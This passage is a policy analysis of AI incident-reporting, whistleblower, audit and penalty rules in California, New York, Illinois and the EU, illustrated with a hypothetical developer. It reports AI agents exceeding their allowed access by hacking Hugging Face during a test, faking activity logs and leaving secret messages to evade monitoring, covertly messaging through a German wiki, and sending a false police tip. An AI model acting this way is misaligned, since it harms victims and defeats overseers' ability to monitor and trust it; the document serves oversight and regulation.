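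A report to a state can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer can choose to send more later. Under the European code, the first report covers the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The developer must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the case, it must send a final report with an analysis of the causes.

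Without such a duty, the company sets the terms of any outside investigation. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine the July incident, but only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed its security failures, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislators and governor may see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

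Keeping an incident report secret makes sense while it describes an unfixed security hole, but is harder to justify a year later. The laws cover so few companies that an anonymous total of incidents will either reveal very little or make the company easy to guess. The state laws also don't require the developer to tell the victim of an incident, who may urgently need to know, for example, which passwords an AI agent took.

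### Deadlines and what starts them

The American entries come from the statutes, including New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

| Law or code | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | The developer finds that an incident has put someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
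| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
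| EU code | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

The European code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because a quick warning can stop an attack from spreading.

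New York nearly adopted California's reporting rules. Governor Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators secured the shorter deadline and a duty that applies once a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened.

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose Alder finds strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March. New York and Illinois would require a report by 4 March. If "discovering" means confirming, California would require one by 4 April, 31 days later. The later start accounts for 19 of those days and the longer reporting period for the other 12.

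A short deadline can also distract the engineers who are trying to stop the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that companies first send a simple notice, then provide the details once they have dealt with the event. That seems right, as long as the details are compulsory.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53, in the text archived by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

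1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

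New York and Illinois use the same definition. The first three kinds all require harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied Alder's best model and nobody got hurt, none of these laws would require Alder to report the theft. The legislature seems to have wanted a modest duty, and a California State Assembly analysis of the bill described its approach as "very light-touch".

Only the deception clause can require a warning before anyone is hurt, and press accounts tend to omit it. The statute's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out deception, and it applies only to that clause. KQED wrote that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was running a hacking test, which is not obviously designed to bring out deception.

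### Whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable

OpenAI says it connected its tests to the break-in on 20 July, so the table counts from that date.

| Law or code | Was a report due? | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The state says no, but the deception clause makes it arguable | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No, because the law takes effect in 2027 | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 23 July, if the law had applied |
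| Illinois SB 315 | No, for the same reason | The emergency management agency and attorney general | 23 July, if the law had applied |
| EU code | Probably, though there are two serious objections | AI Office | 25 July |

#### California, New York and Illinois

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the incident might meet some parts of the deception clause, but they doubted that it met all of them.

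It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had yet reported whether they tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and had faked parts of their own activity logs, a fairly clear way to subvert monitoring.

Arnold and Llerena also thought the evaluation exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

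The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident caused little financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the clause concerns what the model's behaviour shows about risk, so an incident that did little harm could still meet it. SB 53 also names an attack without human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe.

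The findings about the faked logs came out after Snow spoke, and they weaken his answer. A cautious lawyer would probably now advise a developer in OpenAI's position to file the report, which need only be a few sentences long. The date of discovery could still be disputed, because if OpenAI learned about the logs only in August, it could argue that it had not discovered a reportable incident until then.

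A similar break-in after 1 January 2027 would raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois. Their "reasonable belief" trigger requires less certainty about the facts, but it does not widen the definition of an incident.

#### The European Union

The European code is the clearest basis for a report because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks. But under the code, the AI Act's definitions prevail over the code's own, and the Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, doesn't mention them. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's agents did take some private data. Taking it might count as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations if it included personal information.

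The other objection is that OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the break-in. The Act's reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the code has signatories track serious incidents along "the entire model lifecycle". The objection would also be weaker if GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was on the European market at the time.

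OpenAI seems to have told the European Commission about its incident anyway. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly on 21 July, so its message to the Commission would have met the five-day deadline, though it may not have contained everything the code requires. Companies have some reason to report doubtful cases because, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

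### Deadlines that reward slow detection

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to find and report it. Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

California's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident falls 15 days after the company notices it. A false tip that harms nobody is not a critical safety incident. If it were, and Claude had sent it on 10 July and Anthropic had noticed on 10 September, the deadline would have been 25 September, 77 days after the event, and Anthropic could easily have met it. A company that noticed on the first day would have had to report by 25 July, while one that never looked, and so never noticed, would have had no deadline.

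A shorter deadline barely helps. With 72 hours instead of 15 days, the report would still have arrived 65 days after the tip.

TNW describes a similar problem in Europe. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the European Commission, which won't say when it received the report.

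#### Starting the clock at the event

A deadline that ran from the incident itself would remove the incentive to detect incidents slowly. But a developer that discovered an incident after the deadline had passed would already have broken the law, and might find it safest to say nothing. It would be better to keep the deadline that runs from discovery and add a consequence for slow detection. For example, the law could require a developer that took more than 30 days to notice an incident to explain why its monitoring had missed it. The deadline could also run from the date when a competent developer should have noticed the incident, although lawyers would dispute that date.

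The state laws require a report to include the date of the incident but not the date it was discovered, so an official can't tell from the required information whether the report is on time. Before any larger changes, the reporting forms should require both dates and the date of the first warning sign.

#### A duty to monitor

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted to limit these incidents to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

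That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't cover the false tip or the German wiki, since neither seems to have involved confidential information. The monitoring duty is the more valuable half of the proposal, but it would have to specify which activity a developer must watch, because OpenAI already had monitors in July and had not run them on the test that went wrong.

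#### Reporting near misses

The European code calls for near-miss data only when it seems connected to a serious incident. A developer whose models often nearly cause harm, but never do, may therefore have nothing to report.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events based on what can be learned from them. A developer would report behaviour that was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field, or exposed a failure of its safeguards. Their proposal would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that they aren't punished for looking hard for problems.

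Officials could not compare companies by their totals alone, because a company that checks more of its activity will tend to find more near misses. Suppose Alder checks all of its test runs and reports 40 near misses, while a rival with the same number of runs checks a tenth of them and reports 5. At that rate, the rival would have had about 50 across all its runs, more than Alder. Each report should therefore state how much of its activity the company monitored.

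New York may not need a new statute to require developers to report what happened after an incident. Its new office can consider extra reporting requirements, including this follow-up information, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

### Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires regular reports that don't depend on an incident. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but the state must agree to any different schedule.

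Companies file the summaries through the same portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These summaries may be the state's only regular source of information about unreleased models. In a summary filed in June 2026, OpenAI could have mentioned that one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but SB 53 did not require it to do so.

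The duty to summarise "any" assessment is weak because the statute sets no minimum for an assessment, and a company that makes none has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty gives companies an incentive to test less. Alder would break its own framework if it skipped an assessment it had promised in it, but it could promise very few.

A useful minimum would be a list of the models in internal use, what each can connect to, how much of its activity the company monitors, and what the company has found.

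The summaries may also stay with the agency that receives them. SB 53 expressly lets California pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Illinois's law has a similar omission, while New York's allows sharing with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions hard to understand, since evidence of a danger to national security is of little use to a state agency that can't act on it.

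### Protection for employees

An employee can tell the authorities about an incident that managers have misjudged or decided to keep quiet. The four jurisdictions protect that employee very differently.

| | Who is protected | What they may disclose | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees available |
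| Illinois | The same group | The same dangers, or a breach of SB 315 | None spelled out in the new Act; the state's general Whistleblower Act applies |
| New York | Nobody under the RAISE Act | Not covered | General state labour law only |
| European Union | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act; the code adds systemic risks | National laws based on the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive |

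In California, an employee only has to show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a stop to the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would scare other employees out of reporting. The order stays in effect during an appeal.

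Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports through their anonymous internal channel. Any director or officer not accused in the reports sees them each quarter.

Illinois copied the reporting channel but not the rules on proof, court orders and legal fees. The bill amended the older Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The new Act itself creates no private right to sue.

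New York's legislators removed all employee protections from the RAISE Act. The state's labour law still protects workers who report a breach of the law or a substantial danger to public safety, but the RAISE Act does not give them an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates on their reports or yearly notice of their rights.

European protections cover more people. The AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches, and the directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also requires employers to justify any punishment. The code's promise not to retaliate covers information about systemic risks even when nobody has broken the law, but it is only one of the example indicators of a healthy risk culture.

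California's SB 53 defines protected employees so narrowly that it could leave out the people who notice a problem first. Suppose an engineer who maintains Alder's servers sees a test model sending data to the internet. Assessing catastrophic risk isn't part of the engineer's job, so SB 53's protections may not apply. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but the engineer would need reason to think that Alder had broken a law. If the event doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident, Alder doesn't violate SB 53 by failing to report it.

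Even an employee whom SB 53 clearly covers may have little to report under it. One of Alder's evaluators complained that a hacking test reused problems from the model's training data, and a manager closed the complaint without fixing anything. If Alder's framework commits it to testing on unseen problems, the evaluator can report a breach to the attorney general. If the framework requires only "appropriate" testing, the evaluator may have to show a specific and substantial danger to the public, which is much harder to do with one unreliable test result.

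## Checking whether developers comply

One of Alder's evaluators complained that a hacking test reused problems from the model's training data, and nobody fixed the test. A regulator who heard about this would ask whether reusing the problems violated Alder's own safety framework, and whether a framework that allows such a test is good enough.

ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which means finding out whether Alder broke its framework, from adequacy assurance, which means judging the framework itself. Under ARI's federal blueprint, the government could eventually delegate compliance work, because the examiner compares a company's conduct with a fixed, published text. The government would always have to do adequacy work itself, because those judgements help set the next round of minimum standards.

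### Testing models and inspecting companies

A regulator can test a model, or it can inspect the company's records and talk to its staff. It needs to do both.

Suppose Alder's framework requires a test before release in which its filters must block 95 percent of 1,000 attack requests. The launch team skips the test and releases the model, but the filters happen to be excellent. Government testers attack the model, get nothing dangerous out of it and give it a good score. They would have given the same score if Alder had run the test, because running it doesn't change how the model behaves. Only an inspector who asked for the test results would learn that there weren't any. The breach matters even though nobody got hurt, because the filters on Alder's next model may be worse.

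Suppose Alder runs the test on time, scores 97 percent and gets the required signature, but all 1,000 requests were in English and the filters miss the same requests in Hindi. An inspector would find the paperwork in order, but a tester who tried a few languages might find the problem in an afternoon.

Tests can sometimes prove a breach. ARI points out that an evaluation may show that a model crossed a capability threshold and the developer did nothing about it. If Alder promised a filter for every model at Cyber Level 2 and sells a Level 2 model without one, a tester can detect that the filter is missing without access to Alder's files. But a test can't prove that Alder followed its procedures, and a good score doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the testers may have failed to bring out what it can do.

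### Five ways to check

| Method | Who can use it | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | Anyone | A clear breach of a precise promise | Whatever the company left out |
| Formal information request | European Commission | Facts that the company must give on request | Anything the regulator didn't think to ask about |
| Inspecting records and interviewing staff | Federal examiners, under ARI's proposal; the Commission can interview staff | Whether people followed the procedure | Missing records, and tests that were too easy |
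| Testing the model | European Commission, or experts it appoints | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Whether the developer ran its own tests |
| Independent audit | Auditors of large developers in Illinois, from 2028 | Whether the company took the required steps | Whether those steps were enough |

Reading a company's documents takes little effort, but the company writes them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the EU's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to gain the ability to verify those declarations, for example on how much computation a company used and how its models scored in tests.

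A regulator's formal request can reveal more than a developer has published, but a truthful answer can still mislead. In June 2026, OpenAI could have truthfully told a regulator that it had monitors to check its models' written reasoning. The regulator would have had to ask whether those monitors were running on every hacking test to discover the gap that mattered in July.

An inspector who didn't already know about that gap could find it by picking a test and asking to see its monitoring records. ARI would give each developer a standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks. The team would carry out scheduled reviews, and an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra one. The EU's inspection powers are weaker. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can interview a company's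 staff during an investigation. But the powers listed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) do not include a right to enter a developer's offices and go through its files.

The EU's power to test models goes much further. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the European Commission can use it when a company's documents aren't enough, or when the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may ask for, including the source code, the model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Employee-level access lets testers get past a public version's refusals.

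The Commission may also require a developer to turn off any logging that would record the tests, but only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. With that logging on, the developer could read the Commission's questions and train its next model to pass the tests.

Some official testing relies on access that developers grant voluntarily. Cornelißen reports that by September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model months earlier, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Voluntary access is quicker to arrange, but the developer can withdraw it if the results are embarrassing.

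### The EU's first information requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. News reports that give 1 September use the date the Commission spoke publicly about the requests.

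Article 91 of the AI Act allows such requests. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which contains their extra safety duties. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the questions to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
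- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after releasing it to the public

Other questions concerned copyright, including the summary of training data that every developer must publish.

The Commission said it had questioned more than 30 companies but didn't name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv had given the same figure for the copyright questions alone. The Commission's own statement is the better guide to the total, but it doesn't specify how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

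The leading laboratories may not have received requests. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models did, but that the European Commission had left out companies with which it already had a close dialogue. This follows the Commission's stated approach of starting with "technical compliance dialogues" and using formal powers when those aren't sufficient. Before August, Christoph had suggested that the AI Office ask every company that signed the Code of Practice to show how it was keeping its commitments. That would have given the office a common baseline for comparing developers.

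A small office can learn a lot from informal dialogue, because engineers tend to talk more freely when a lawyer hasn't checked every sentence. But the Act's fines for false or incomplete answers apply to formal requests, so a company that gives a misleading answer in an informal meeting seems to risk less. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents.

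The questions Virkkunen described also have a gap, because one about monitoring after release would not have revealed the danger behind the Hugging Face break-in.

#### The staff behind the requests

Published staff numbers for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027.

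The other figures can be reconciled with these. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counts only the unit that evaluates models. McNeil wrote in July that 38 more people would begin monitoring companies, apparently reporting the 2027 recruitment as if it had already happened. A European Commission page puts the whole office at more than 125 people, but that number is probably old. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave the same number when the office still had no lead scientific adviser, and the Commission has since announced that it filled the post, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

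If the 71 people only followed up the August requests, there would be a little over two people for each of the about 30 companies. They also have other work, because the AI Office enforces rules for products such as chatbots when the same company makes the product and the model behind it. The expert panel that reviewed Boeing's safety culture held more than 250 interviews to examine that one company. According to Christoph, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

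### How many decisions to check

No examiner can trace every safety decision at a large laboratory, so examiners take samples. Suppose 5 percent of Alder's safety decisions break its framework, and an examiner picks 20 decisions at random. Each one has a 95 percent chance of being fine. The chance that all 20 are fine is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent, so the examiner has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one breach. In general:

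chance of finding a breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the share of decisions that break the framework and *n* is the size of the sample. The formula is accurate when the sample is a small part of the total. If Alder had made only 40 decisions and 2 broke the framework, a sample of 20 would include at least one breach about 76 percent of the time.

Finding no breaches in a sample of 20 decisions is weak evidence of compliance. Even if 14 percent of all decisions were breaches, a sample of 20 would contain none about 5 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one breach when 5 percent of decisions are breaches, the examiner needs to check 59 decisions. If each takes two days to trace through emails and test results, the work would take one person 118 days, roughly half a working year.

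The formula also treats every decision as equally important. Releasing a new flagship model matters more than approving a small change to a filter, so an examiner should check all 12 of Alder's releases each year and sample its other decisions.

#### Missing records

All of this assumes that the examiner samples from a complete list. Suppose Alder made 1,000 decisions, 50 of them breaches, and 40 of those breaches are missing from the register. The examiner sees 960 decisions with 10 breaches, a rate of about 1 percent, and a sample of 20 now has only a 19 percent chance of including one. If all 50 are missing, the examiner would find none even by reading every entry.

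People who skip a step often skip the form as well, so breaches are more likely than other decisions to go unrecorded, even if nobody at Alder has destroyed any records.

To avoid this problem, the examiner should build the list from sources other than the register. Alder's computers log every test run, its finance team pays for the computing time, and its customers know when each model became available. If those sources point to 1,000 decisions and the register contains 960, the examiner should begin with the missing 40. The law should also treat a missing record as a breach in itself, because otherwise a company that has violated its framework will be better off losing the evidence.

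Computer logs can also be wrong. OpenAI's agents, for example, faked parts of theirs. An examiner therefore needs at least one source of evidence that the models under test couldn't write to.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit. METR interprets the audit as procedural, so it would check whether developers comply but not whether their safety processes are adequate.

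An auditor can check whether Alder's filters blocked 95 percent of attack requests, but has almost no standard for checking a promise of "appropriate safeguards." An annual audit could therefore make vague promises even more attractive to developers, unless the state also sets minimum requirements for frameworks.

The framework duty in Illinois also starts in 2028, so an auditor who arrived early that year would have little history under the state's law to examine. By then, however, large developers will have been following California's version for two years.

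California and New York both considered mandatory audits and dropped them. California's SB 53 lost its requirement for outside evaluators before it became law. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required annual outside audits, but the law now requires none.

The most likely explanation is that the bills that passed mostly followed existing industry practice, which is also how CSIS explains the loss of the "kill switch". Letting an auditor review internal decisions was a much bigger step than publishing a framework or inviting some outside testers. An audit mandate would also have required companies to buy a service that hardly existed. ARI wrote in August 2026 that there was still no healthy market for independent verification. Once New York had agreed to follow California's text closely, it had little reason to restore a requirement that California had removed.

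Illinois has allowed almost 18 months from the governor's signature for a market for compliance checks to develop. It may not develop in time, but the requirement should help by creating demand, since accounting firms and testing companies will not train people for work that nobody has to buy.

### Assurance levels

The word "audit" can mean anything from a week of reading documents to years of close supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

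Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the best outside testing that companies already accept. The auditor has to take much of the company's information on trust. Higher levels give the auditor more access and reduce that dependence. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Countries would want that level of confidence before relying on a treaty.

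The missing records at Alder show why the levels matter. A Level 1 auditor who samples from Alder's own register would probably report a clean result in good faith. A Level 4 auditor would have to assume that the register might be false and look for ways to prove it. If both reported a clean result, neither the public nor a legislator could tell the reports apart without a label stating the audit level.

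The highest audit level is still more a research goal than a service a company can buy. If a legislature required it today, auditors would claim to have reached it when they had not. A legislature would do better to require every audit report to state the audit's level and list what the auditor could not see.

### Moving examinations to private auditors

ARI's blueprint starts with government examiners and lets accredited private auditors take over some of the compliance work later, in three phases.

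1. The government examines every covered developer itself.
2. The government and one accredited auditor both examine the developer in each risk domain. The developer chooses the auditor.
3. Two accredited auditors examine the developer in each domain. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The plan has five risk domains: weapons of mass destruction (including explosives), hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. Each domain advances to the next phase separately, and only after an official certifies against fixed criteria that enough qualified auditors exist. Hacking tests might reach the second phase while manipulation tests are still in the first. By the third phase, Alder would face up to ten examinations per cycle, five by auditors it chose and five by others, though one firm could do several of them.

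The government would also keep doing a share of the examinations in every domain and every phase. This would keep its examiners in practice and let them repeat an auditor's work to check the result. If two examinations of the same company differed markedly, the regulator would review both, and an auditor that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

Comparing two auditors' reports is a useful check, but the auditors will expect it. If both audit firms get in trouble when one report is harsh and the other is mild, each has a reason to aim for the middle. Repeat examinations by the government are a better protection, because an auditor can't predict which of its audits the examiners will redo.

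### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor who depends on Alder for work has a reason to keep Alder happy. ARI would have developers pay audit fees into a regulator-run fund, which would pay the auditors. That stops a developer from withholding payment after a bad report, but developers could still avoid hiring auditors known for being strict. The government-assigned auditor in the third phase addresses this, but in the second phase the only private auditor is the one the developer chose.

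ARI would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from any one developer. A low cap would be hard to meet because so few companies are covered. If five developers paid equal fees, a specialist firm that audited all five would get 20 percent of its revenue from each, and one that audited two would get 50 percent. A 15 percent cap would then exclude every specialist and leave the work to large accounting firms with many other clients, which may know much less about AI. ARI says the cap should depend on the size of the market, so in the early years it would have to be too high to have much effect.

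The same shortage of qualified firms makes it hard to rotate auditors. A new auditor has no friendships to protect and may notice problems the old one had grown used to, but it also has to learn how Alder works. If only three firms are qualified in a domain, and two are examining Alder while the third has just finished, no firm is left to rotate in. ARI would also rotate the government's teams and restrict people from moving between examiners and the developers they examine.

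The EU faces this problem with the outside experts who test models for the Commission. The Commission's regulation requires officials to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule the expert out, which is probably wise, because many people who can test a frontier model well have recently worked for a company that makes one. Each expert must also declare any interests, and a developer can object to an appointment.

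Liability is harder to get right. ARI would give auditors some protection from lawsuits while the government is examining the same domain, partly to encourage firms to enter the market, and remove it as the public comes to rely on their work. It warns that nothing could be worse for frontier safety than a large auditing industry with immunity for its own negligence. But a lawsuit can recover only what a firm has, and an auditor with $20 million in annual revenue could not pay for a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage. Losing its accreditation would put the auditor out of business just as surely as a lawsuit, and the regulator could revoke it before anything went wrong.

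ARI also insists that passing an examination must never protect the developer from being sued. If it did, Alder would be paying for legal protection and would look for the auditor who charged the least for it.

### Government examiners or private verifiers

The main argument for private verifiers is that the government may not have enough staff. ARI, which wants the government in charge, expects it to keep enough expertise but probably not enough people to examine every developer in every domain continuously. The AI Office's experience supports this concern. When Transformer wrote about its hiring, the office had attracted some well-known researchers but still had no head for its safety unit. Private firms can pay more and hire faster, and several of them working separately may notice things that one agency would miss.

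Unlike contractors, government examiners can punish a company that lies to them and can see secret intelligence about people who might misuse a model. They also don't lose a customer when they write a harsh report.

Government regulators can be too close to a company, as when FAA managers overruled their own oversight team on Boeing. A government may also have political reasons to favour a national champion or to hold back a company it dislikes. Private auditors with a published method would make either problem easier to see, because officials who ignored their findings would have to explain why.

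ARI's sequence seems the best option for compliance work. Whether Alder ran a promised test is a factual question that a supervised contractor can answer as well as an official can. The danger is that the first phase never gets enough examiners, and the government then certifies private auditors as ready just because it is short of staff. ARI's fixed criteria are meant to prevent this, and they would work better if the official who certifies the auditors as ready didn't also run the understaffed agency.

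## Penalties, stop orders and lawsuits

If an examiner proves that Alder skipped a test its framework required, whether Alder skips another depends partly on the consequences. The American state laws rely mainly on fines. The European Union can also order a model off the market. In 2026, state officials and nonprofits asked courts to make developers change how they build and test their models.

### Fines and how to count violations

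The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives four grounds for fining a large frontier developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The fine depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill. They also exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

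New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also fines developers per violation. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include breaching duties under the EU AI Act, giving the European Commission misleading answers, refusing it access to a model and ignoring its orders.

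Congress has considered other approaches to enforcement. A September 2026 bill from Senators Schatz and Warner would impose daily penalties. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), published the same month, describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies.

California's penalty section doesn't specify how to count violations, and the number of violations can affect the total fine more than the maximum for each one. Suppose Alder's framework requires it to pass a filter test before release and publish the score within 10 days. Alder skips the test, releases the model on 1 April, publishes nothing and withdraws the model at the end of 30 April. The attorney general could count the untested release as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or add the missing score as a second, which raises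 the maximum to $2 million. If each day on sale counts separately, the release alone amounts to 30 violations and the maximum is $30 million.

This uncertainty gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by counting each day of noncompliance as a separate violation and capping total penalties at a share of revenue.

California courts have sometimes counted violations of older laws in ways that led to large penalties. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court counted each of some 240,000 misleading communications as a violation, at $1,250 each. Nobody knows whether a judge would count violations of SB 53 the same way. The comparison may not help the state much, because a safety framework is one document on a website and skipping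 one test is one event.

### What a month's head start is worth

Suppose Alder has grown to $20 billion in annual revenue. Skipping a required test would let it release its next model a month early, which it expects would add $100 million in profit. It thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a regulator will detect the breach and impose the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Time Alder takes to earn that much revenue | Expected fine at 25 percent |
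|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 26 minutes | $250,000 |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | $250,000 |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes | $750,000 |
| EU | $600 million | 11 days | $150 million |

If Alder cares only about money, it should skip the test whenever the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. California's $1 million fine would not change that decision even if detection were certain, because it is 1 percent of the gain. The state would have to prove 100 violations to take the profit away, or 400 if Alder expects to escape the fine three times out of four.

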